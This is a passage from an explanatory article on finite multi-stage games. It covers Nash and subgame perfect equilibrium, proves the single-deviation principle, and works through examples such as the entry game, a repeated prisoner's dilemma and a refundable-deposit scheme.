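# Single-Deviation and Iterated Strict Dominance Arguments for Equilibrium in Finite Multi-Stage Games

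## What is a finite multi-stage game, and what makes a strategy profile an equilibrium of one?

A multi-stage game with observed actions models several people or firms making choices in stages. They all choose at the same time within a stage, and each sees what the others did before the next stage starts. Economists and political scientists use such games to study market entry, bargaining, voting and repeated dealings between rivals. The usual question is whether a set of plans, one per player, is an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by departing from their own plan while the others keep to theirs. Two common arguments for showing that a set of plans is an equilibrium use the same few definitions. The single-deviation argument tests changes to one action at a time, and iterated strict dominance discards bad plans in rounds.

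### Players, stages and histories

A multi-stage game has a set of players and, at each stage, a set of available actions for each player, which can depend on earlier moves. Often only one player has a choice to make at a given stage. Bocconi University's *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a game theory textbook, handles this by giving each idle player a single action, "wait", so that one definition covers both chess and games in which everybody moves at once.

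A history is the record of everything the players have done up to some point. The empty record at the start is also a history. A history is terminal if the game ends there. Each terminal history gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how much that player likes the game ending that way. When players are unsure how the game will end, the theory assumes they care about their average payoff, weighted by probability.

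Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II*, calls a game finite if it has finitely many histories. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that chess is finite if the third repetition of a position ends the game automatically. Under the official rules, however, a player has to claim the draw, so a game could in principle go on forever if neither player does.

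The stages need not be dates. Selten (1994) pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, that many models put one decision before another because it is the longer-term one. His example is a model of two firms that choose production capacity first and prices second. A real firm could set a price before it builds a factory, but it makes sense to treat capacity as fixed when prices are under discussion. For the definitions below, all that matters is what each player knows when choosing.

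### Two games

In the entry game, an entrant decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent has to itself. If the entrant stays out, the game ends with 0 for the entrant and 2 for the incumbent. If it enters, the incumbent either accommodates, which gives each firm 1, or fights a price war, which gives each firm −1. The game has five histories: the start, Stay out, Enter, Enter followed by Accommodate, and Enter followed by Fight. The incumbent moves only after Enter. Textbooks vary the payoffs (Bocconi University, for example, gives the incumbent 0 in a price war), but each firm still ranks the three endings the same way.

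The other game is a prisoner's dilemma that two players play twice. In each period they choose at the same time between cooperating and defecting, with these payoffs (row player first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players see the result of the first period before they choose in the second, and each player's payoff for the game is the sum over the two periods. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate throughout and 2 if both defect throughout. If both cooperate in the first period and only one defects in the second, the defector gets 3 + 5 = 8. The game is finite because the number of periods is fixed and known. The University of British Columbia's *Repeated prisoner's dilemma*, a classroom exercise, has the same payoffs, but it is not finite because a die roll after each round determines whether play continues, so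 no round is sure to be the last.

### Strategies and profiles

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action at every history where the player moves, including histories that play will never reach. For example, in the twice-repeated game, the plan "cooperate first, then copy what the other player did" has five entries, one for the start and one for each of the four possible results of the first period. The strategy needs all five entries, even though two of those results involve the player having defected in the first period, which the plan itself rules out.

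Osborne and Rubinstein admit that this is more than most people would mean by a plan. They suggest reading the extra entries as the other players' beliefs about what this player would do after deviating from the plan. The drawback is that, in a game with three or more players, an equilibrium then assumes that all the others hold the same beliefs about what a given player would do after a deviation. In *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, Battigalli (2026) says that a strategy can be either a description of how a player would behave at each history or a plan in the player's mind, and that the mathematics is the same under both interpretations.

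A profile is one strategy for each player. It determines how the game unfolds. The players take the actions it specifies at the start, then the actions it specifies at the history that results, and so on until the game ends. Histories reached this way are on path, and all others are off path. A player's continuation value at a history is the payoff that player expects from there onward if everyone follows the profile. Suppose the profile is Stay out for the entrant and Fight for the incumbent. The incumbent's payoff from the game is 2, but its continuation value at the off-path history Enter is −1.

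### Nash equilibrium and the empty threat

Any finite multi-stage game can be written as a strategy table, which treats the players as choosing complete strategies simultaneously. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* starts from such a table, in which each player has a finite set of strategies and each combination of strategies gives every player a definite payoff. The table for the entry game is small.

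| Entrant \ Incumbent | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

A strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies if no other strategy would give the player more against them. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. In symbols, write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ,

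uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The inequality is weak, so a player may be indifferent between the equilibrium strategy and another strategy. Allowing this indifference causes a problem in the entry game.

Two of the four strategy profiles are Nash equilibria. (Enter, Accommodate) is one, because the entrant would drop from 1 to 0 by staying out and the incumbent would drop from 1 to −1 by fighting. (Stay out, Fight) is the other. The entrant would drop from 0 to −1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whether it plans to fight or accommodate, because nobody enters. At (Enter, Fight) either firm would gain by switching, and at (Stay out, Accommodate) the entrant would gain 1 by entering, so neither profile is an equilibrium.

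The game has more equilibria if players can use mixed strategies, choosing among ordinary strategies at random with fixed probabilities. If the incumbent fights with probability q, the entrant's expected payoff from entering is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. Staying out is a best reply whenever q is at least one half, and each such q gives another Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out.

The equilibria without entry all share a flaw, which is that the incumbent keeps its monopoly by threatening a price war it would have no reason to fight. If the entrant entered anyway, the incumbent would get −1 from fighting and 1 from not fighting. Karl-Göran Mäler called such threats "empty" in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 prize. Selten had raised the problem in 1965 with an example that Slantchev (2008) reproduces in *Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*. One player can end the game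 at 2 each or hand the move to a second player, who then picks between (3, 1) and (0, 0). The second player would like the game to end at once, and a threat to pick (0, 0) achieves that in a Nash equilibrium, even though carrying it out would give the second player 0 instead of 1.

The definition of Nash equilibrium allows these profiles because it compares payoffs only from the start of the game. An action at a history that play never reaches has no effect on those payoffs, so the definition allows any action there. Slantchev adds that the problem arises only at off-path histories. If a Nash equilibrium is random enough that every history occurs with positive probability, a bad choice at any history would lower some player's payoff from the start, so the Nash condition would already exclude it.

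### Subgame perfection

Selten's remedy was to require a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those off the path of play. A profile that meets this condition is a subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame is what remains of a game after some non-terminal history, treated as a game in its own right, and the whole game counts as one. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the incumbent's decision after entry. The twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma has five, the whole game and a single-period game after each of the four first-period results.

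In the subgame after entry, the incumbent gets −1 from Fight and 1 from Accommodate. Fight is not a best reply there, so (Stay out, Fight) is not subgame perfect. The versions in which the incumbent mixes are not subgame perfect either, because any positive probability on Fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff after entry. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore (Enter, Accommodate).

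Whether (Stay out, Fight) is subgame perfect depends on the order of moves, which the strategy table doesn't show. If the two firms each chose once, at the same time, with the payoffs in the table above, the only subgame would be the whole game, and (Stay out, Fight) would be subgame perfect. The result also changes if the incumbent can commit to a response before the entrant decides, a version that *Extensive Form Games* (Ozdaglar, 2010) considers. With the payoffs used here, an entrant facing an incumbent committed to fighting would get −1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out. The incumbent gets 2 by committing to fight and would get only 1 by committing to accommodate, so it commits to fight, which makes the threat credible.

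Subgame perfection can rule out some Nash equilibria and still leave more than one. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, one person proposes how to split two apples and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Any of the three splits can occur in a Nash equilibrium, and so can disagreement. Among strategies without randomness, there are only two subgame perfect equilibria. In one the proposer keeps both apples, and in the other each person gets one. Both are subgame perfect because a responder who is offered no apples gets nothing whether they accept or reject.

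### Dominated strategies

A player's strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, gives that player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. It is weakly dominated if some other strategy never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one.

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of strict dominance because defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Fight in the entry game is only weakly dominated. It does worse than Accommodate if the entrant enters but equally well if the entrant stays out, and because of that tie, an equilibrium could include Fight.

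### Why anyone wants a shortcut

In principle, the definitions are enough to settle every question by brute force. Suppose both players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma defect at every history. *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2026) gives this profile as the solution for any fixed number of periods, and Selten notes that the game has no other subgame perfect equilibrium. How much work would it take to check directly that the profile is subgame perfect?

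Osborne counts a player's strategies by multiplying the numbers of actions available at all the histories where the player moves. In his example, a player with six such histories and 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 actions at them has 288 strategies. In the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player moves at 1 + 4 = 5 histories with two actions at each, so each has 2⁵ = 32 strategies. A direct check compares the proposed strategy with 31 others in the whole game and with one other in each of the four second-period subgames. These 35 comparisons per player are tedious but feasible.

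A third period makes the direct check impractical. Each player now moves at 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories and so has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 strategies. The check therefore needs more than two million comparisons per player.

Some of these strategies are duplicates because they differ only at histories that the player's own earlier actions rule out. Merging the duplicates cuts the 32 strategies of the two-period game to 8, but the number still grows very quickly with more periods. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, cites over two billion strategies per player for five rounds, which matches the merged count of 2³¹. The full count is 2³⁴¹, which has 103 digits. Merging also discards the choices at the ruled-out histories, which subgame perfection needs because it requires a sensible choice even after a player's own mistake.

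The single-deviation argument is meant to prove that a profile is subgame perfect by checking only deviations in which one player changes their action at one history and then returns to the profile. Iterated strict dominance is meant to prove that no Nash equilibrium uses a strategy deleted in any round of removing strictly dominated strategies, so if only one profile is left, it is the only Nash equilibrium.

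## Why is it enough to check one changed action at a time?

Two changes to a plan can be profitable together even if neither helps alone. Suppose a firm can build a factory at a cost of 2 and, if it builds, can then open the factory to bring in 5. The firm plans not to build, and to leave the factory idle if it does build, so it gets 0. If it changes only the first decision, it gets −2. If it changes only the second, it still gets 0, because there is no factory to open. If it changes both, it gets 3.

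In a finite game, it is enough to test one changed action at a time, as long as the test covers every history. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, describe the general worry that if a player moves twice, a check of the first move takes the second as given, so it could miss a gain that requires changing both. In the firm's case, the test catches the problem at the history Build, even though the firm's plan never reaches it. The plan leads to −2 from there and opening leads to 3, so changing that one action gains 5 and the plan fails the test.

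### The principle

Fix a profile s. Write Vᵢ(h) for player i's continuation value at history h, and Qᵢ(h, a) for what player i expects after taking action a at h if the others act as s prescribes and everyone, including player i, follows s from the next stage on. The gain from a single deviation is

gᵢ(h, a) = Qᵢ(h, a) − Vᵢ(h).

The single-deviation principle is the theorem that a profile of a finite multi-stage game with observed actions is subgame perfect exactly when gᵢ(h, a) ≤ 0 for every player i, every history h where that player moves, and every action a available there. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, calls a strategy that passes this test "unimprovable". A strategy still passes if a deviation leaves the player's payoff unchanged. Testing non-random actions is enough even if the profile involves randomness, because the expected payoff from a random choice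 is an average of the payoffs from the individual actions and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

Checking one changed action at a time saves many comparisons because the numbers of alternative actions at different histories are added instead of multiplied. For Osborne's player with 288 strategies, it takes 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 comparisons, while a direct check takes 287 for the whole game alone. *Kuhn's Theorem* (Nebel, Mattmüller and colleagues, 2013) lists all five comparisons needed for a small game in which one player has eight strategies and the other has four.

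### Undoing the last change

The easy direction of the proof is that a subgame-perfect equilibrium has no profitable single deviation. A single deviation at h is one of the deviations available in the subgame that starts at h, so if it were profitable, the profile would not be a Nash equilibrium of that subgame.

For the other direction, suppose s passes the test everywhere but is not subgame perfect. Then at some history h, some player i has a strategy t that gives i a higher payoff than s from h onward while the others keep to s. Because the game is finite, t differs from s at only finitely many histories.

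Let h\* be a changed history, either h itself or one that can follow h, with no further change after it. From h\* onward, t differs from s only in its action at h\*, so it is a single deviation. Since s passes the test, this deviation gains nothing. Let t′ be the same as t, except that at h\* it takes the action s prescribes. From h\* onward, t′ gives at least as high a payoff as t.

It remains to see what this does to the payoff from h, where t had its advantage. Play starting at h reaches h\* with some probability p, which is the same for t and t′ because they agree everywhere else. If play misses h\*, the two strategies lead to the same results. Therefore

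(payoff of t′ from h) − (payoff of t from h) = p × [(payoff of t′ from h\*) − (payoff of t from h\*)] ≥ 0.

So t′ still gives a higher payoff than s from h, with one fewer change. We can repeat this step, removing the latest remaining change each time, and the advantage over s never shrinks. When only one change is left, the strategy still gives a higher payoff than s from h. A single changed action can raise the payoff from h only by raising it at the history where the change occurs, so the remaining change is a profitable single deviation. This contradicts the assumption that s passes the test.

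The same argument gives a way to find a single profitable change in any profile that has a profitable deviation. We start with the deviation's last change. If that change is profitable at the history where it occurs, we stop. If not, we drop it and check the one before. In the factory example, we stop at the first step because the last change, Open, gains 5. Nebel and colleagues shorten the argument by starting with a profitable deviation that has as few changes as possible. Its last change must be profitable where it occurs, since otherwise dropping it would leave a profitable deviation with fewer changes.

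The proof works for any number of other players because their strategies stay fixed throughout. Player i therefore faces an ordinary decision problem in which the others' moves happen with known probabilities. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* proves the result this way, for one person choosing a path through a tree. Nebel and colleagues note that the result also holds with simultaneous moves and with chance moves such as dice rolls.

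The proof relies on players seeing all earlier moves, which lets player i change an action at one history without changing actions at any other. When players cannot tell some histories apart, the value of an action also depends on their beliefs about which history they have reached. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) covers such games with a broader test, which changes a player's actions throughout a piece of the game at once.

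### How the gains add up

Behind the proof is an identity that gives the exact gain from any alternative strategy. Suppose player i switches from s to t and the others do not switch. Let h₀, h₁, …, hₙ be the histories that play then passes through before the game ends, and let aₖ be player i's action at hₖ. If player i has no choice to make at a history, the gain there is 0. Then

(payoff of t) − (payoff of s) = the expected value of gᵢ(h₀, a₀) + gᵢ(h₁, a₁) + … + gᵢ(hₙ, aₙ).

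This sum covers the histories that the alternative strategy reaches, but it uses their values under the original profile, so histories off the original path matter.

If V at a history includes whatever the player has already earned, then Qᵢ(hₖ, aₖ) is the expected value of V at the next history, and each gain is that expected value minus V at the current history. When the gains are added, the intermediate values cancel. This leaves V at the end of the game, which is the payoff that t earns, minus V at the start, which is the payoff of s, so the identity holds.

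Here is the sum for the firm that switches from "don't build, leave idle" to "build, open":

| History | Value under the original plan | New action | Value of taking it once | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | Build | −2 | −2 |
| Build | −2 | Open | 3 | 5 |

The gains add up to 3, which is how much more the new plan pays than the old one. The first gain is negative because we calculate it assuming that the factory will stand idle, and the second is the gain from dropping that assumption.

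The identity gives a shorter proof of the principle. If no single-step gain is positive, their sum cannot be positive, whichever history play starts from. The identity also shows how small gains can add up over a long game, which matters when small violations are tolerated.

In reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to make sequences of decisions, this identity is called the performance difference lemma, and the single-step gains are called advantages. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states it for a fixed number of stages and credits Howard (1960) and Kakade and Langford (2002). *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites Kakade and Langford's paper as one of the first to state it for discounted problems, in which later rewards count for less. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the discounted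 version with the same cancelling sum. These papers compare two ways a single decision-maker can behave, and a player whose opponents' strategies are fixed is in the same position.

### The twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma

The table below applies the test to two profiles. In the first profile, both players defect at every history. In the second, both cooperate in period one, and each cooperates in period two only if both cooperated in period one. Both profiles treat the players alike, so only one player needs checking. Each cell gives the payoff from the prescribed action, followed by the payoff from the other action. The period-two rows count only that period's payoffs, since period one is already over.

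| History | Always defect | Cooperate, then cooperate only if both did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, against 1 | 6, against 6 |
| Both cooperated | 1, against 0 | **3, against 5** |
| Only this player cooperated | 1, against 0 | 1, against 0 |
| Only the other cooperated | 1, against 0 | 1, against 0 |
| Both defected | 1, against 0 | 1, against 0 |

"Always defect" passes the check at all five histories. In the second period the opponent defects, so defecting gives a payoff of 1 and cooperating gives 0. In the first period, defecting gives 1 now and 1 later, while cooperating once gives 0 now and still 1 later, because the opponent defects in the second period whatever happened in the first. By the principle, the profile is subgame perfect.

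Under the conditional profile, a player gains nothing by defecting in the first period. Defecting gives 5 instead of 3 in that period but 1 instead of 3 in the second, so both actions give a total of 6. After both players have cooperated, however, a player gains by defecting, which gives 5 instead of 3 with no later period left for punishment. This history is on path, so the profile is not even a Nash equilibrium. A player who cooperates first and defects second gets 8 instead of 6. The identity gives the same total gain of 2, with 0 from the first step and 2 from the second.

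Changing the profile to prescribe defection after mutual cooperation too would not sustain cooperation in the first period. The second-period payoff is then 1 whatever happened in the first. Cooperating in the first period gives a total of 3 + 1 = 4 and defecting gives 5 + 1 = 6, so the profitable deviation is now in the first period.

The check took five comparisons per player instead of 35. With three periods it would take 21 instead of more than two million.

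### Dynamic programming and backward induction

Ray credits the principle to David Blackwell, who formulated it in 1965 for dynamic programming, a method for solving long decision problems by first working out the value of each later position. Ogawara restates a related theorem of Blackwell's, under which a policy is optimal if the decision-maker cannot gain by changing its first step and then returning to it. Blackwell's 1965 problems had only one decision-maker and no final step, and later rewards counted for less.

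Game theorists came to the same idea from backward induction. Kamiński's *Backward Induction* (2017) finds it as a general procedure in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, for two players with opposed interests, and credits Harold Kuhn with clarifying it in 1953. The procedure applies to finite games in which one player moves at a time. It starts at a last decision, selects the action that is best for the player who moves there, replaces the decision with the resulting payoffs, and repeats. If two actions tie, it continues separately for each. In the entry game, it leads to (Enter, Accommodate), the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

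Selten introduced subgame perfection, the equilibrium concept that matches this procedure, in 1965. In finite games with one mover at a time, backward induction finds exactly the subgame perfect equilibria, at least among profiles without randomness. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out that this is essentially the single-deviation principle. At each history, backward induction picks an action that is best given the choices already fixed for later, including the player's own, so that action passes the single-deviation test. Nebel and colleagues use this to prove Kuhn's theorem that every finite game of this kind has a subgame perfect equilibrium. They build a profile from the end of the game backward, so it passes the test, and the principle then implies that it is subgame perfect.

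The test still works when players move simultaneously, but sometimes no profile without randomness passes it. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always wants to switch. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this difficulty. Its second period has a single equilibrium, worth 1 to each player, and adding that 1 to every first-period payoff leaves defection the better action there too. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the general result: if a one-period game has only one Nash equilibrium, then the only subgame perfect equilibrium of its finite repetition plays that equilibrium in every period.

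The Bocconi University textbook by Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito divides the principle into two theorems. Both concern one player who plans against fixed beliefs about what the others will do. The player can plan by "folding back", which means working backward from the end, giving each history the value of the best action available there, and choosing an action that achieves that value.

The *folding-back principle* is that a strategy passes the single-deviation test exactly when folding back could have produced it. The test values each action using the strategy's own later actions, while folding back uses the best later actions. The two conditions agree at the last stage, where there are no later actions. If they agree at all later histories, every action at the current history has the same value under both, so they agree there too.

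The *optimality principle* states that folding back produces a strategy exactly when no other complete strategy gives a higher payoff from any history. Together, the two theorems give the single-deviation principle for one player. The principle extends to the whole profile if every player's beliefs match what the others' strategies prescribe.

Battigalli works through a case in which a player can take a sure payoff of 2 or enter a game where two people each choose a venue. The player gets 3 if both choose the player's favourite, 1 if both choose the other venue, and 0 if they choose differently. Suppose the player thinks the other person is equally likely to choose either venue. After entering, the player expects 1.5 from choosing the favourite and 0.5 from choosing the other venue, so entering is worth 1.5, which is less than 2. Folding back gives the plan "stay out, but choose the favourite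 if in". Changing either action alone would lower the player's expected payoff at the history where it applies.

The theorem is split because its two claims need different assumptions. Battigalli treats folding back as the basic idea of rational planning, since players who can predict their own later choices have to plan around them. Showing that the resulting plan is also the best complete plan requires preferences that stay consistent over time. The undoing argument relies on this consistency when it carries a comparison at h\* back to h. Players who maximise expected payoff satisfy the condition, but someone who wants today to save next year's bonus may prefer to spend it when it arrives. A plan to save then fails the test next year, even though replacing it with a plan to spend is worse by today's preferences.

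### When the game never has to end

The principle can fail if a game has no last stage. For example, suppose one player chooses in every period whether to stop or continue. Stopping at any point gives a payoff of 0, and continuing forever gives a payoff of 1. The plan "always stop" passes every single-deviation check, because continuing once and then stopping also gives 0, but the plan "always continue" gives 1. Nebel and colleagues use an example of this type to show why the principle needs a limit on the length of the game.

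The proof fails because "always continue" has no last change to undo. The identity also fails, since every single-step gain is 0 and the gains sum to 0, but the true gain is 1. The intermediate values still cancel, but the payoff of 1 never enters the sum because there is no final stage.

Checking one changed action at a time can fail even without the ties that leave this player indifferent at every step. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give a two-player example. The players take turns, and either can end the game when it is their move. If the game ends at move n, both get 1/n when n is even and −1/n when n is odd. If it never ends, both get 1. Suppose the first player, who has the odd moves, always continues, and the second always stops. At move 2, the second player gets 1/2 by stopping and only 1/4 by continuing once and then stopping at move 4. Whichever move the game has reached, the player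 whose turn it is does strictly worse by changing only that action. But the second player could get 1 by always continuing, so the profile isn't even a Nash equilibrium.

Researchers who study infinite games have named the weaker properties that can still hold there. *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* (2016) calls a profile a *very weak* subgame perfect equilibrium if no one-shot deviation is profitable in any subgame, and a *weak* one if no deviation with finitely many changes is. "Always stop" has both properties, since any finite number of changes can be undone one at a time, starting with the last, without lowering the payoff. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) defines the corresponding versions of Nash equilibrium, which consider deviations only from the start of the game. These two versions differ even in a finite game. The plan never to build or open the factory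 is a very weak Nash equilibrium but not a weak one, because two changes together raise the payoff from 0 to 3.

A condition called *continuity at infinity*, which Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger trace to Fudenberg and Levine (1983), restores the full principle. A game satisfies it if, for every ε > 0, there is a stage K such that any two plays that agree through stage K give each player payoffs less than ε apart, so the distant future makes little difference to anyone's payoff. The stopping game violates the condition because the payoffs from stopping after K periods and from never stopping differ by 1, however large K is.

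Discounting is the usual way to satisfy it. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma is repeated forever and a player's payoff is a weighted average over periods, with period t weighted by (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹ for some δ between 0 and 1. Payoffs in a single period lie between 0 and 5, so two plays that agree for the first K periods differ by at most 5δᴷ. With δ = 0.9, the difference is below 0.1 once K reaches 38.

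Manea's proof uses the condition to reduce the problem to the finite case. Suppose a deviation gains ε. By the condition, there is a stage K such that whatever happens after it changes the payoff by less than ε/2. If the player returns to the original strategy after stage K, the deviation still gains more than ε/2. This shortened deviation has a last stage with changes, so undoing it stage by stage leads to a profitable single deviation, as in a finite game.

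The principle holds under weaker conditions than continuity at infinity. For games with one mover at a time, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove it under a one-sided condition, which roughly means that payoffs may drop suddenly in the limit but may not jump up. If continuing forever gave a payoff of −1 instead of 1, the stopping game would still violate continuity at infinity, but "always stop" would be optimal and the test would give the right answer. They also show that the principle holds in these games without any continuity condition if each player moves only finitely many times in any play, because every deviation then has a last change.

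## How is the test used to prove that a constructed profile is an equilibrium?

Economists often start with an outcome, such as rivals who cooperate, and look for an equilibrium that produces it. They specify play that leads to the outcome and a response to every possible departure, then use the single-deviation test to prove that the resulting profile is subgame perfect. Most games have too many histories to check one by one, so it helps to design a profile for which a few comparisons cover them all.

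### The working method

1. Prescribe an action for each player at every history, including histories where several players have deviated at once.
2. Sort the histories into classes, so that within a class the profile prescribes the same actions and leads to the same future payoffs.
3. Compute the continuation values for each class.
4. For each class, player and alternative action, write the inequality that rules out a profitable single deviation.

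MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* applies this method to the infinitely repeated entry game, with the same payoffs as before. In the profile it tests, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates only if the incumbent has accommodated before. The game has infinitely many histories, but they fall into two classes: those in which the incumbent has accommodated and those in which it has not.

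If the incumbent has accommodated before, the profile prescribes entry and accommodation in every later period, whatever happens now. A single deviation therefore changes only current payoffs, and neither player gains from one, just as when the game is played once.

If the incumbent has never accommodated, the entrant gets 0 by staying out and −1 by entering once. Should the entrant enter anyway, the incumbent can fight, for −1 now and 2 in every later period, or accommodate, for 1 now and 1 in every later period. With discount factor δ, fighting passes the test if

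−1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 2/3. A sufficiently patient incumbent can therefore make a credible threat that would be empty if the game were played once. If δ is below 2/3, this one failure is enough to show that the profile is not subgame perfect.

The test does not require computing the payoffs from joint deviations at the history being tested, because each inequality changes one player's action and holds the others fixed. The profile must still specify play after a joint deviation, since the game could continue from there.

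Second, some punishments pass the test automatically. LSE's *Repeated Games* shows that repeating an equilibrium of the one-period game regardless of history is always subgame perfect. A player who deviates once gains nothing in that period, because the others are playing an equilibrium, and changes nothing later. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, uses the same observation to show that every repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium. A profile that responds to every deviation by switching permanently to a one-period equilibrium therefore needs checking only at histories where nobody has deviated.

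### A game with refundable deposits

In the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation failed because players had no way to punish a defection in the last period. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) adds a punishment that works even in that period. In each period, a player may leave money with a neutral intermediary, who returns it at the end of the game unless the player was the first to deviate.

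Each of the T periods runs as follows:

1. The players choose their actions simultaneously.
2. They see all the actions and receive their payoffs for the period.
3. Each decides whether to pay a deposit, whose size the rules fix in advance, and everyone sees who paid.

After the last period, the intermediary pays the refunds. If everyone has taken the target actions and paid every deposit, each player gets an agreed refund w, which cannot exceed that player's total deposits. If anyone has deviated, the first deviator gets nothing and the others get back what they paid, up to w. If several players deviate first at the same moment, the one with the lowest number counts as the first deviator.

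In the constructed profile, players take the target actions and pay their deposits as long as nobody has deviated. After any deviation, players stop paying deposits and switch permanently to the one-period Nash equilibrium that is worst for the first deviator.

After a deviation, no player can gain by changing their action, because the others are playing a one-period equilibrium and the action affects neither later play nor the refund. Paying a deposit can't help either, because it raises the refund by at most the amount paid, and the refund comes later or, in the last period, at the same time.

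That leaves the histories where nobody has deviated. For a given player, let cₜ be the payoff from the target action in period t, bₜ the highest payoff from any other action, dₜ the deposit, and v the player's payoff in each period of punishment. If n periods remain after period t, then the profile passes when

(cₜ − dₜ) + δ(cₜ₊₁ − dₜ₊₁) + … + δⁿ(cₜ₊ₙ − dₜ₊ₙ) + δⁿw ≥ max(cₜ, bₜ) + δv + … + δⁿv

for every player and every period. The left side is the value of continuing to cooperate and pay, including the refund. The right side is the value of the best deviation followed by punishment.

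No deposit appears on the right side because the proof assumes that a player who takes the wrong action also withholds that period's deposit. This is a single deviation, even though the action and the deposit are separate decisions, because the profile prescribes withholding after a wrong action. Withholding is also better for the player, who has already lost the refund and would gain nothing by paying. So if the inequality makes it unprofitable to take the wrong action and withhold, taking the wrong action and paying is unprofitable too.

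A player can also take the target action and withhold only the deposit, which gives cₜ in that period and leads to the same punishment. The maximum on the right covers both cases. Sometimes withholding the deposit is the only tempting deviation. In one of Salizzoni and colleagues' examples, players take turns using a shared resource, and the player whose turn it is already gets the highest payoff by using it.

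### Two periods, with numbers

In one example, two players play a prisoner's dilemma twice, with a discount factor of 0.9. In each period, mutual defection gives each player 0, mutual cooperation gives each 0.6, a lone defector gets 1, and a lone cooperator gets a negative amount, say −0.2. The deposit is 0.4 in the first period and 0 in the second, so players make no real deposit decision in the second. The refund is 0.4.

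Each player has 21 decision points: the start, a deposit decision after each of the four possible results of the first period, and an action after each of the 16 combinations of results and deposit decisions. The decision points fall into five classes. Each value in the table includes only the payoffs still to come, discounted to the period in which the player decides.

| History | Prescribed action | Value of the prescribed action | Value of the alternative |
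|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Cooperate | 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 | 1 |
| Both cooperated | Pay | −0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Both cooperated and both paid | Cooperate | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | 1 |
| Someone defected, deposits now due | Withhold | 0 | −0.04 or −0.4 |
| Someone defected or withheld, second period | Defect | 0 | −0.2 |

The third row is the easiest place to start because the first two rows use its value. After both players have cooperated and paid, cooperating again gives 0.6 plus the refund of 0.4, for a total of 1. Defecting forfeits the refund and also gives 1, so it is no better. That value of 1 is worth 0.9 when discounted to the first period, which makes paying the deposit worthwhile and cooperating at the start worth 1.1.

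In the fourth row, a player who pays after someone has defected loses the whole 0.4 if they were the first deviator. Otherwise they get it back a period later, when it is worth 0.36, so they lose 0.04. The last row leaves out any refund a player has already secured, because it is the same whether the player defects or cooperates.

No alternative does better than the prescribed action, so the profile is subgame perfect. In the last period, the player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. This tie does not affect the proof, but a player with even a slightly stronger reason to defect would defect. The tie occurs because the refund is set at its minimum. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that the refund must at least equal the gain from defecting in the last period, which here is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

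A slightly larger deposit breaks the tie. If the first deposit and the refund are both 0.45, cooperating in the last period gives 1.05, compared with 1 for deviating. The value of cooperating at the start falls only from 1.1 to 1.095, because the player gives up a little more money for one period. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest requiring cooperation to beat deviation by a chosen margin. This protects cooperation against small errors in the assumed payoffs but makes the deposits more costly.

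The example also shows why the deviation has to include withholding the deposit. Suppose the discount factor were 0.7. Cooperating at the start would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.9. A player who defected and still paid the deposit would get only 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so if we checked only this deviation, we would wrongly conclude that the profile is an equilibrium. A player who defected and withheld the deposit would get 1, which is more than 0.9, so the profile would not be an equilibrium.

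### Another equilibrium of the same game

With a discount factor of 0.9 and the original deposits, players can also end up defecting in both periods and paying nothing. Suppose nobody ever pays a deposit and both players defect in the first period. In the second period, both cooperate if both cooperated and paid in the first, and otherwise both defect.

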